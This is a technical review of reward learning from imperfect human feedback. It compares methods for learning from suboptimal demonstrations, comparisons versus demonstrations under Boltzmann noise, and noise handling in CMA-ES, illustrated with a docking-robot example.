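If the demonstrator is consistently slow, recording a thousand drives only gives a more precise estimate of her 30-second average. Cloning and feature matching will both reproduce that slowness. A Boltzmann learner will search for a reward that favors slow driving, perhaps by assigning value to open floor. The recordings alone can't show that she would rather have been faster.

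Data from several people fall somewhere in between. If 60% of the drives come from skilled drivers who act alike, a learner that copies the most common action will copy the skilled drivers. If only 30% do, and the unskilled drivers share a habit, it will copy that habit instead. Collecting more drives from the same people doesn't change these proportions, but it does show how each person differs from the others, which a learner may be able to use to work out who is skilled.

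### Estimating who is skilled

ILEED, a method that Beliaev and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats each demonstrator as a mixture of an expert and someone who acts at random:

P(action) = q · P(expert takes it) + (1 − q) / (number of actions)

The learner fits the expert's policy and everyone's skill q together, without any quality labels. Suppose there are four possible actions, and the expert always takes the same one. A driver with q = 0.9 takes it 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, so she is 37 times as likely to take the expert's action as any other given action. For a driver with q = 0.3, the ratio is only 2.7. One choice by the skilled driver therefore outweighs three opposing choices by drivers with q = 0.3, but not four. *REALM* (2026) uses the same mixture to train language models on data from annotators of unknown skill.

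Real mistakes are rarely uniform, though. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random actor with an unknown, worse policy, and assumes that all demonstrators mix this policy with the same good one in different proportions. Its method, LEOS-IL, trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each state and action. Actions that come mostly from skilled demonstrators are probably good, and demonstrators whose actions are mostly good are probably skilled, so the method alternates between estimating the quality of the actions and the skill of the demonstrators.

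Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would fit the data equally well, much like flipping the sign of the trust values in the previous section. Pan and colleagues settled this by asking an expert about five recorded actions, and found that asking about one worked about as well. The robot then practises in the simulator, with a reward based on the estimated chance that an action is good.

Tests of the method used six simulated demonstrators. The last column of the table shows the results for GAIL when it received only the good actions. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations.

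| Task | Share of good actions per demonstrator | Cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 10–90% | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Four-legged walking | 5–15% | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Two-legged walking | 10–90% | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Two-legged walking | 5–15% | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These returns are high for data in which nine out of ten actions may be bad. When the demonstrators had similar skill, the first stage was much less reliable, and only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled good were good. Practice in the simulator raised that share to between 88% and nearly 100%.

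However, the test suited the method. Every demonstrator mixed actions from the same two trained policies, as the theory assumes, whereas real drivers each have their own bad habits. Pan and colleagues also set the share of actions that the second stage treats as good to the true average, which nobody would know in a real application. Cloning and ILEED did not include practice, so practice alone may explain part of the method's lead over them.

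### Ranking the demonstrations, or spoiled copies of them

Rankings can show how to improve on the demonstrations, even if every demonstration is poor. If the owner ranks her 25-second drive above her 30-second drive, and both above her 40-second drive, a reward model trained on those rankings can score a 20-second drive higher still. T-REX outperformed its demonstrations on Hopper this way, even with about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order.

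Brown and colleagues give a condition under which a learner is sure to beat the demonstrator. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the demonstrator's regret has to exceed

(mismatch in feature counts) + 2 · (largest reward error in any state) / (1 − γ)

The mismatch is between the learned policy and the best one, and γ is the discount factor, which gives each step slightly less weight than the one before. With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of at most 0.01, the second term is 2 points. The owner's regret is only 1 point, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will outperform her. The condition is easier to meet for a worse driver, whose regret is larger.

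They also prove that each random comparison halves the range of possible weights on average, so about seven would rule out 99% of it if all the comparisons were correct.

D-REX needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, then deliberately makes the clone worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting runs from least to most noisy, fits a T-REX reward model to that ranking, and trains a policy on the reward. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, the policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Beam Rider it scored 7,220, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. Each score is the best of three training runs.

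D-REX thus replaces a fallible judge with a rule that runs with less noise are better. The rule is sometimes wrong because a noisier run can turn out better by luck. Those errors average out over many runs, but errors caused by the demonstrator's habits do not. If the owner always stays close to the left wall, the policy cloned from her demonstrations does too, and added noise pushes it away from the wall. The reward model would then learn that staying close to the wall is good.

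The rule also ignores how much worse one run is than another. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that with three runs, D-REX's loss always places the middle run's reward halfway between the other two. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise therefore get the same rewards as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%. When they added noise to trained policies in ten environments, performance usually followed an S-shaped curve. Such a curve fitted the results with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

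SSRR, a successor to D-REX, learns a rough reward through ordinary IRL, uses it to score noisy runs, and fits an S-curve to the scores. It then trains the final reward model to match the curve. On running, hopping and four-legged walking, its policies improved on the demonstrations by 163%, 192% and 141%, compared with 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX. A real robot arm also learned a table-tennis stroke with 40% more topspin than its human teacher's. Because the initial reward still comes from imperfect demonstrations, SSRR is no better protected than D-REX against errors the demonstrator makes consistently.

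### Rewards that fit every imperfect demonstrator

Kim and colleagues avoid modelling mistakes altogether. Someone declares a limit s for each demonstrator, the most by which that person's return could fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps a reward r only if, for every demonstrator,

(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r) ≤ s

If the owner declares that she is at most 1.5 points below the best, the learner discards every reward under which she would be further below it. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards, so adding bad drivers can't bring back rewards that good drivers ruled out. But the declared limits have to be true. If she is actually 2 points below the best, the learner permanently discards the true reward, as APRIL did after a wrong answer.

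Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how far the truly best policy can fall short under any remaining reward. The first is that the shortfall is small if some demonstrator, or some mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost like the best policy and has a low limit.

The second guarantee doesn't require a good demonstrator. A reward is wrong if the truly best policy falls short by more than δ under it. The learner discards a wrong reward if some demonstrator's actual shortfall under a correct reward is within δ of the declared limit, and switching to the wrong reward raises the truly best policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The switch then pushes the demonstrator's shortfall over the limit. If the demonstrators together rule out every wrong reward in this way, the truly best policy falls short by at most δ under all the remaining rewards.

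This was tested on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, and each simulated demonstrator knew about some of the portals. The table shows how far the best policy under the learned reward fell short, where 0 is perfect. The Boltzmann learner used β = 1 for every demonstrator.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |
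| Twenty, who know from 1 to all 20 portals | 0.002 | 0.330 |

Twenty poor demonstrators with different strengths were nearly as useful as a group that included a perfect one. The Boltzmann learner gained almost nothing from them, because at any portal 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing. In a second test, five demonstrators could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned score ranked the correct answer above a near miss 75% of the time. The Boltzmann learner averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

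The second guarantee holds only if the limits are nearly exact, but someone who can say so precisely how bad each driver is already knows a good deal about the goal. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.

They also constructed a dataset on which T-REX fails although every comparison is correct and one demonstrator is perfect. In docking terms, a run can end in the dock, beside it or out in the hall, and only docking has any value. Ann always docks. Ben and Cal dock 5% of the time and otherwise stop beside the dock. Dee always ends up in the hall. The learner hears that Ann, Ben and Cal are each better than Dee, and has one unit of reward to divide among the three endings. If t is the share for docking and σ is the logistic function, the hall gets nothing and the log-likelihood is

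2 · ln σ(0.05t + 0.95(1 − t)) + ln σ(t)

This is highest at t = 0, so the learner assigns all the reward to stopping beside the dock. Two comparisons favour that ending and one favours docking.

The example shows that correct rankings may not be enough, but the failure depends on the judge never having compared Ann with Ben. If the learner also had the ranking that Ann is better than Ben, about 94% of the reward would go to docking. The failure also depends on the fixed total of reward, which T-REX's neural network doesn't have. The feasible-set method succeeds on this dataset because Ann's limit is set to zero, which amounts to giving the method the information that she is perfect, and T-REX never received that information.

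## At the same level of human error, do comparisons or demonstrations give the better policy?

Whether comparisons or demonstrations give the better policy depends on how much error the person makes and on what "the same level of error" means. A robot usually learns more from a single demonstration than from a single comparison if the person is reliable, but it can learn more from the comparison if the person is very unreliable.

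### One demonstration as many comparisons

The Boltzmann model treats a comparison as a noisy choice between two runs and a demonstration as a noisy choice among many more. Jeon and colleagues build it into a framework called reward-rational choice, which also covers indirect feedback. The framework describes each piece of feedback by the options the person could have chosen and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, pressing the off switch translates into the robot's run so far, followed by standing still.

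To learn from a demonstration, an algorithm has to assume what else the demonstrator could have done, whereas a comparison specifies the options. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward. For example, if the docking robot's controls can't make a tight turn but the algorithm assumes they can, it will wrongly infer that the owner prefers a wide turn.

A perfect demonstration shows that the chosen run is at least as good as every alternative, so with 100 possible runs it implies 99 comparisons. If the owner drives the fifth-best run instead, only four of those comparisons are wrong, a flip rate of 4%. But all four involve the runs that are better than hers, which the robot most needs to learn about.

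Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in eight simulated grids of 625 squares, where the reward depended on the colour of each square. The learner chose ten questions in four of the grids, and they measured regret in the other four, averaging the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed it further. A learner that could ask for either did best by starting with demonstrations and then moving on to comparisons, which is the order Ibarz and colleagues had chosen by hand for Atari.

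The simulated person never made a mistake, and the learner discarded every reward function that contradicted an answer. The finding that demonstrations should come first therefore reflects how much information each kind of feedback can carry, and it may not hold for someone who drives badly.

### What comparisons can add when nobody errs

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a related result. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the goal should choose examples. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and each error-free answer rules out some of the possible weights. With unlimited answers, they prove that comparisons leave a smaller set of weights than demonstrations do:

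(weights that fit all comparisons) ⊂ (weights that fit all demonstrations)

The proof is that comparisons can show whatever a demonstration shows, namely that the best run from some starting point beats the others from that point. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre runs, which optimal demonstrations never do. The smaller set is strictly smaller if at least one such ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations.

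Narrowing the set of possible rewards doesn't always improve the policy. If the owner has shown the best run from every starting point in her flat, every remaining reward ranks those runs at the top, so knowing which of two bad runs is worse won't improve the robot's docking there. That comparison may help in another flat, where the best run is unavailable and the robot has to choose between routes she never drove. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain in others, because some combinations of features never occur in the first.

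With a limited budget, the order reverses. In an experiment on a small grid with two features, demonstrations ruled out more of the possible weights than comparisons did at every budget from 1 to 20 random pieces of feedback, with 100 repetitions per budget. Comparisons came close only at budgets of 15 or more.

In tests of the learned policies, the choice of environments and examples mattered more than whether the teacher gave comparisons or demonstrations. A learner was taught about 40 environments, and its regret was measured in ten others. When the teacher chose the environments and examples carefully, regret was zero or close to it with both kinds of feedback. When the teacher chose at random, some regret remained, and demonstrations worked comparatively well. In a task with lava to avoid, random pairs of runs seldom differed in whether they touched the lava, so many comparisons taught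 the learner nothing useful.

Mistakes would change this result, because a single wrong answer rules out the true weights, as it did in APRIL. If 5% of answers are wrong, there is a 64% chance that 20 comparisons include at least one mistake. Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work.

### Why an unreliable person may do better with comparisons

Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who makes mistakes. The person moves through a grid of 100 squares in four colours to a goal in the corner, and one move in ten goes wrong by chance. The reward gives each colour a value. The learner starts with 1,000 candidate rewards and updates the probability of each after every piece of feedback. For each kind of feedback, the researchers calculated how much they could expect the most informative question to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

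They gave the person the same β for comparisons and demonstrations. Demonstrations were more informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β. They call this surprising, since a demonstration is a choice from far more options.

A small example shows how the long list can become a disadvantage. Suppose the owner has four docks and wants the robot to use one of them, but the learner doesn't know which. There are 100 possible runs, one to each dock and 96 that end somewhere else. A run to her chosen dock earns 1 point and any other run earns nothing. She either drives the robot through one run or compares two runs that end at different docks, picked at random. The robot then goes to the dock that seems most likely to be her choice.

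| β | She drives to her dock | Robot then chooses correctly | She answers correctly, if her dock is in the pair | Robot then chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 26% | 73% | 37% |
| 3 | 17% | 37% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 99% | 50% |

A robot that guessed would be right 25% of the time. At β = 1, the owner's demonstration gives the robot almost no information because she nearly always ends up at one of the 96 useless places. The comparison is better because it excludes those places. At β = 5, she usually reaches her dock, and the comparison is the weaker source because half the time it doesn't include her dock. The two are equally good at a β just below 4.

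Without the 96 useless runs, the demonstration would be better at every β above zero, so the crossover depends on the task as well as the person. Ghosal and colleagues built a more general example in which the crossover came at a β of about 1. They also show that a well-chosen comparison is more informative at every β when the learner already knows which aspect of the reward is in doubt and demonstrations include some uninformative options.

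Their crossover is in information gained per question, which isn't the same as regret. It also assumes that the learner knows β.

### The cost of trusting someone too much

In a calibration phase, Ghosal and colleagues gave the person four known rewards, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and estimated β as the value that made this feedback most likely. The estimates were off by about 0.05 on average. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward, and the researchers measured its regret on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 is a random one.

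With very unreliable simulated people, a learner with a fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one given the true value. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did much less harm. The paper offers three propositions to explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it.

The third is the most important. If the person chooses c when a better option c* was available, then

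P(c | true reward) ≤ exp(−β · (R(c*) − R(c)))

so the probability of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The second proposition is that a higher assumed β makes the learner more confident, with its belief concentrated on fewer rewards. Together they mean that a learner who overrates someone can become nearly certain of the wrong reward.

Suppose the docking robot's owner wrongly prefers a 50-second run to a 20-second one that scores 3 points higher under her true reward. The learner is comparing that reward with a rival reward under which both runs are equally good and either answer has a probability of one half.

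| Assumed β | Chance of the wrong answer under her true reward | Right answers needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | about 2 |
| 1 | 4.7% | about 4 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | about 21 |

The imbalance arises because a right answer can at most double the odds in favour of her true reward, while a wrong answer can cut them by any factor. The limit is double because a right answer has a probability of one half if the two runs are equally good, and at most one under her true reward. If her real β is 1, she gives about 20 right answers on this pair for every wrong one. A learner that assumes β = 5 needs 21 to offset each wrong one, so with enough answers it will conclude that the two runs are equally good.

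The first proposition is too strong. According to it, if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also changes with the reward. If a driver never takes the short route with the scrape, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the assumed penalty for a scrape grows, so the true penalty of 3 points is never the most likely. It is still true that, with K options, the true reward always gives the best one a probability of at least 1/K, so the choices of someone who always picks the best option can never make the true reward look almost impossible.

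Underestimating β is therefore safer, but it still has drawbacks. In the scrape example, assuming β = 0.5 made the robot take detours of up to 49 seconds to avoid damage worth 30 seconds. The grid experiments limit this kind of error because they fix the overall size of the reward. Even there, underestimating β increased the error in the learned colour values, though it hardly affected regret. Underestimating β can also slow a learner that chooses its own questions, as the 2013 grid experiment by Akrour and colleagues showed. The slower learner then shows people pairs that are harder to compare.

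When the learner can choose between kinds of feedback, the β it assumes for each also determines which kind it asks for. In one test, the simulated person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for both overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons. Using the correct β to choose questions made a large difference. In another test, the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 for comparisons, but the learner assumed 10 for all feedback. It was already asking mainly for demonstrations, the more reliable kind, so using the correct β to interpret the answers helped more than using it to choose questions.

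### The same bias can spoil one and spare the other

A person's faults may not affect her demonstrations and her comparisons equally. An owner who is too optimistic about whether a door will be open may demonstrate the short cut when the long way would be better. When she compares two finished runs, her optimism doesn't matter because she can see whether the door was open. Ghosal and colleagues make this point about any bias in how someone expects the world to respond to actions.

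Short-sightedness affects both comparisons and demonstrations, but comparisons seemed more vulnerable to it in the simulations. The learner recovered the reward well over a narrower range of short-sightedness from comparisons than from demonstrations, even when it knew exactly how the person was biased. Fitting β still helped within that range.

Another simulated demonstrator was both short-sighted and preoccupied with the most intense moment of a run. Regret was 0.37 for a learner that assumed β = 1, 0.11 for one that fitted β, and 0.05 for one that was given both biases. Fitting β can therefore prevent much of the regret even when the Boltzmann model is wrong. But it does so by lowering the weight of all the person's choices of that kind, so it doesn't show the direction of her errors.

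### Seven people and a slippery grid

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people aged 21 to 58 on the same grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen showed the reward, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to achieve. To test the learner on one reward, they fitted β to that person's feedback on the other four. This gave 35 trials.

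The demonstrations were deliberately hard. The grid advanced six steps a second, and a person who didn't press a key in time kept sliding in the same direction. A demonstration lasted at most 25 steps, or about four seconds. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how many steps each run had spent on each colour, so they could work out the better run by arithmetic.

| Feedback | Fitted β against β = 1 | p-value |
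|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted was better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chose between them | Fitted was much better | 0.0001 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The p-values here are for differences between two ways of treating β, and none is for the difference between comparisons and demonstrations. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the value of β mattered little for comparisons.

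The large benefit in the last row is still relevant, because a learner can request more comparisons from someone known to drive badly but judge well. But the study doesn't show that people in general judge better than they drive, because its interface made that result almost certain. The demonstrations also always came first, so people had more experience with the rewards before the comparisons. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are less informative than 35 independent trials.

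The gap may well be in the same direction outside the laboratory. In his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) argues that people demonstrate badly because remote control is difficult, robots have many joints to move at once, and people have limited attention. He also notes that each comparison reveals little, and proposes choosing the questions that should reveal the most.

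### Noise in the recordings and noise in the rewards

Metz and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with neural networks and ten simulated tasks. Six involved walking, running or swimming bodies, three involved driving on a highway, and one was the task of sweeping an object into a hole. They simulated six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by a trained expert policy
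- corrections, in which the expert replaces a poor clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a reward to a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such descriptions

Each dataset had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptions. The clips came from policies at different stages of training. The datasets excluded comparisons in which the two returns were nearly equal. One reward model was fitted to each type of feedback, and a policy was then trained on its scores, usually with five datasets per task.

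Without noise, several types of feedback gave competitive policies. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions were generally best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a jointed body has to swim forward. Comparisons had no overall advantage, but they did relatively well when there was little feedback. This seems to contradict the finding that demonstrations are most useful early on.

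The difference may come from how Metz and colleagues used the demonstrations. They paired each expert clip with random behaviour and trained the reward model to prefer the expert clip, so each pairing counts as one easy comparison. Jeon and colleagues and Larian and colleagues instead treat a demonstration as better than every alternative. A reward model trained to distinguish an expert from a random policy may learn little about what separates a good run from a mediocre one.

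They then added noise at several levels, with three training runs per level. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, and Walker, a two-legged walking task, noise made the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons correlate much less with the true reward. The reward model trained on demonstrations had a lower correlation before noise was added, but noise changed it less. The correlation did not predict the policy's performance well. In Humanoid, policies performed nearly as well as the expert even when the correlation was low, particularly with demonstrations. In Ant, a four-legged walking task, policies performed much worse than the expert despite a high correlation.

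Policies were often surprisingly robust to noise, and descriptions were the most robust type of feedback. The differences between tasks are less clear, because Metz and colleagues describe HalfCheetah as more susceptible to noise in one passage and as more robust than Swimmer in another.

Moderate noise sometimes improved the policy, most noticeably with corrections. Noisy descriptions also beat perfect ones in Swimmer. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise acts like label smoothing, by stopping the reward model from exaggerating small differences between similar clips. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause, and with three runs per noise level, some of the improvements could be due to chance.

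### Are the two kinds of noise comparable?

Metz and colleagues use a single noise level to control the noise in all six types of feedback, and they describe the resulting amounts of noise as comparable. But the formulas suggest that the same level degrades comparisons much more than demonstrations.

For comparisons, the noise added to each clip's return has a standard deviation equal to the noise level times the whole range of returns, before values are cut off at the ends of the observed range. For demonstrations, the standard deviation is the noise level times the standard deviation of each recorded state or action. If returns followed a bell curve, 10,000 of them would span nearly eight standard deviations, so the same noise level would add several times more noise to returns than to states or actions, relative to how much each normally varies.

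At level 0.1, a simulated judge would misrank two clips from the middle of the range about 24% of the time if their returns differed by a tenth of the range. At level 0.5, the judge would misrank the best and worst clips in the dataset about 22% of the time, an error rate few human judges would reach. In a demonstration at level 0.5, each wheel speed would be off by about half its usual variation. If the errors at each step were independent, the average over 50 steps would be off by only about 7% of that variation.

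The label on a noisy demonstration also stays correct. The reward model still learns to score the expert's clip above random behaviour, however noisy the clip is, whereas a noisy comparison can train the model to score the worse of two clips higher.

Finally, blurring a recording doesn't reproduce the effects of driving badly. If the docking robot's owner oversteers, the robot ends up somewhere else and she has to steer back. Metz and colleagues changed the recorded numbers without running the simulation again, so the expert still reached the goal and the errors had no consequences. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. The blurred recordings leave out both the crashes that real errors could cause and the useful recoveries that could follow them.

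The smaller effect of noise on demonstrations therefore doesn't show that IRL or behavioural cloning tolerates human error better. The reward model learned from demonstrations isn't standard IRL. Behavioural cloning was only a baseline. They trained a small network on about 500,000 recorded states and actions, and they describe no cloning runs with noisy recordings.

### The same error rate in a language model

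Language models usually learn first by imitating example answers and then from comparisons. Even if a tenth of the examples and a tenth of the comparisons are wrong, the result depends on how the model uses them.

Suppose every question has a good answer and a bad one, and 10% of the example answers are bad. With unlimited data, a model that imitates the examples will give the bad answer 10% of the time. If 10% of the comparisons are reversed instead, the reward model scores the good answer ln 9 higher than the bad one. A model trained on that reward will also give the bad answer 10% of the time if it starts by giving each answer half the time and the penalty for moving away from its starting point has a weight of 1.

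Halving the penalty lowers this to 1.2%. But an imitating model that always gives its most likely answer would never give the bad one. In this case the difference comes from how strongly each model favours the option with more support, not from the kind of feedback. Corrupted examples can also be bad in many more ways than a comparison can. A slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one each count as one bad example.

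### Equal in what?

There are several reasonable ways to define "the same error" for comparisons and demonstrations. The example of the owner with four docks shows how much the definition matters. The percentages are the robot's chances of choosing the right dock.

| What is equal | With comparisons | With one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1, one comparison | 37% | 26% |
| β = 5, one comparison | 50% | 70% |
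| 27% of choices wrong, one comparison | 37% | 80% |
| β = 5 and equal time, three comparisons | 99% | 70% |
| Same person, β = 5 as a judge and 1 as a driver, one comparison | 50% | 26% |

Theoretical work usually assumes equal β for comparisons and demonstrations because the Boltzmann model covers both, but the same β doesn't produce the same error rate. At β = 3, the owner answers 5% of the relevant comparisons wrongly and drives to the wrong place 83% of the time. Equal β therefore implies that her driving is much worse than her judgement. Jeon and colleagues show that for a given list of options, each β corresponds to one average shortfall from the best option. With a different list, the same β gives a different shortfall.

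If she instead makes mistakes equally often as a driver and as a judge, demonstrations have a large advantage. To be right 73% of the time, she needs a β of only 1 as a judge but about 5.6 as a driver, because the driver also has 96 useless alternatives to avoid. A successful drive identifies one dock out of four, while a correct answer only shows which of two docks is better.

Comparing the two methods at an equal number of judgements requires deciding what counts as one judgement. A demonstration can count as one choice among all possible runs or, in the model that Ghosal and colleagues use, as a separate choice at every step. If each step counts, a 25-step demonstration should be matched against 25 comparisons. In the 2012 experiments, APRIL needed only about 15 comparisons to match IRL, although the expert input contained no mistakes for either method.

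Someone paying for the feedback probably cares most about which method works better for the same amount of human time. In the table, the owner answers three comparisons in the time it takes to drive once, comparing two docks, then the other two, and then the winners. This gives the robot a better chance than one demonstration at every β above zero, so the crossover disappears. Three to one may be too generous to comparisons for docking, where the owner has to watch both runs before she answers. People took about 12 seconds to judge a pair of robot-arm videos with the plain viewer, while a demonstration in the seven-person study took about four seconds of driving. Ghosal and colleagues leave time and mental effort out of their model and list both as future work.

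Testing the same people on both tasks avoids having to define equal error. It measures what each person can provide, including any bias that affects only one of the tasks. But the result is specific to those people and that interface, and a better joystick, longer clips, or a viewer that hides collisions could reverse it.

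## How does noisy evaluation affect evolutionary search?

In each generation, CMA-ES samples a batch of policies from a normal distribution, sorts them by score, and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the better half. It also stretches the distribution along directions that recently led to improvement and adjusts its overall width. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, give the default batch size for n parameters as 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, which is 10 for a policy with 10 parameters and only 24 for one with 1,000.

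Suppose the docking robot tries four variants per generation, runs each once and keeps the two with the highest scores. A variant's score is its true return plus luck, such as an easy start or a slipping wheel. The table shows the variants early in the search, when they differ widely, and late, when they are all good. Each variant's luck is the same in both cases.

| Variant | Luck | True return, early | Score, early | True return, late | Score, late |
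|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| B | −0.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| C | +0.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| D | −0.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

Early on, the robot correctly keeps C and D. Later it keeps C and A, the worst variant, and discards D, the best. This makes the population worse, because the average true return of A and C is 7.7, slightly below the average for all four variants.

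If the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chance of ranking two variants wrongly depends on the gap between them as follows.

| True gap | Wrong order after one run each | Runs of each variant for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 1 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 6 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 34 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 136 |

Near a smooth peak, the return falls with the square of the distance from the best policy. When the population of variants becomes half as wide and half as far from the peak, the differences in return between variants shrink to a quarter, and telling them apart takes 16 times as many runs.

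This assumes additive noise, which stays the same size throughout the search. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) studies noise proportional to the quantity the search is minimising. If that quantity falls to zero at the best policy, so does the noise, and the last steps need not be harder than the first.

### Outliers and lucky scores

Ranking limits the harm that one wildly wrong score can do. CMA-ES weights variants by rank, and with 10 variants its default weights for the best five are about 43%, 26%, 17%, 10% and 4%. Suppose a sensor fault gives one variant 1,000 points while the other nine score 7. A search that weighted variants by their scores would give the faulty one 94% of the weight. CMA-ES gives it 43%, the same as if it had scored 7.1. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel describe ranking as much less susceptible to noise than estimating returns or gradients.

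But 43% is still a lot of weight to give what may be the worst variant in the batch. The order alone doesn't show whether a variant came first by luck or because it was the best. Swapping first and second place matters much less, because it shifts only 17 percentage points of weight between two good variants.

CMA-ES draws a new batch each generation and doesn't carry over the old winners. An elitist strategy keeps its best policy until another scores higher, so it can get stuck on a lucky score. Suppose a policy with a true return of 7 once scores 8.5. With the same noise as before, a policy with a true return of 7.8 has only an 8% chance of beating that score in one run, and even a perfect policy, with a true return of 8, has only a 16% chance. Any policy that does replace the old one sets an even higher score to beat, and it may also have been lucky.

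A policy that keeps its score from one lucky run can beat better challengers. Running the best policy again each time it faces a challenger solves this, because it is unlikely to be lucky every time. The same problem occurs when a human judge always compares new runs with a recording of one lucky run.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to run each variant several times. Averaging m runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m but requires m times as many runs. Choosing m is difficult because the best number changes during the search.

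*CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) describes three versions of CMA-ES that adjust to noise automatically. One, UH-CMA-ES (uncertainty handling), scores a few randomly chosen variants twice to estimate how unreliable the scores are, then sets the number of runs for the whole batch. Another, PSA-CMA-ES, changes the batch size to try to keep its estimate of the right direction equally accurate. A larger batch needs more runs per generation, but the centre moves to an average of more variants, so the errors in their scores partly cancel out.

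The third version, LRA-CMA-ES, changes how far the centre and shape of the cloud move in each generation. A simple model shows what a slower search gains. Suppose each generation's scores point to a peak that is off by a random error with standard deviation e, and the centre moves a fraction a of the way there. In the long run, the centre's distance from the true peak has a standard deviation of

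e · √(a / (2 − a))

This is e if the centre moves all the way, a third of e at a = 0.2 and a tenth of e at a = 0.02. But the search takes about ten times as many generations to arrive at a = 0.02 as it does at a = 0.2. Making the variants more alike, unlike moving the centre more slowly, would narrow the gaps between them and make them harder to rank.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel use a statistical race to decide how many times to run each variant. They run every variant and compute a confidence interval for its average score. They select a variant once its interval lies above those of enough rivals to guarantee it a place in the better half, and discard it once its interval lies below those of enough rivals to rule this out. They rerun only the undecided variants.

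With Hoeffding's inequality, the interval after t runs extends on either side of the average by

R · √(ln(2b / δ) / (2t))

where R is the range of possible returns, b is the number of intervals the race may calculate and δ is the permitted chance of a mistake. This is very cautious. For 10 docking variants with returns between 0 and 10, δ = 5% and a limit of 50 runs each, the interval still extends about 3 points either way after all 50 runs. Bernstein's inequality uses the measured spread of the scores and does better when that spread is small compared with the range, but in this example only after more than 200 runs.

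When a race reaches its run limit without a decision, the strategy selects by average results and raises the next race's limit by half. In the experiments, the limit started at 3 runs and could rise to 50. The races used few runs at first and mostly the full 50 during final tuning.

The table shows how many settings of each method were reliable, meaning that more than 80% of trials succeeded with the mountain car, or more than 50% with the jointed swimmer.

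| Task | CMA-ES with Hoeffding race | CMA-ES with Bernstein race | CMA-ES, fixed number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 18 of 32 |
| Mountain car, noisy sensors | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 |
| Swimmer, 3 parts | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 11 of 12 |
| Swimmer, 4 parts | none | none | 5 of 12 |

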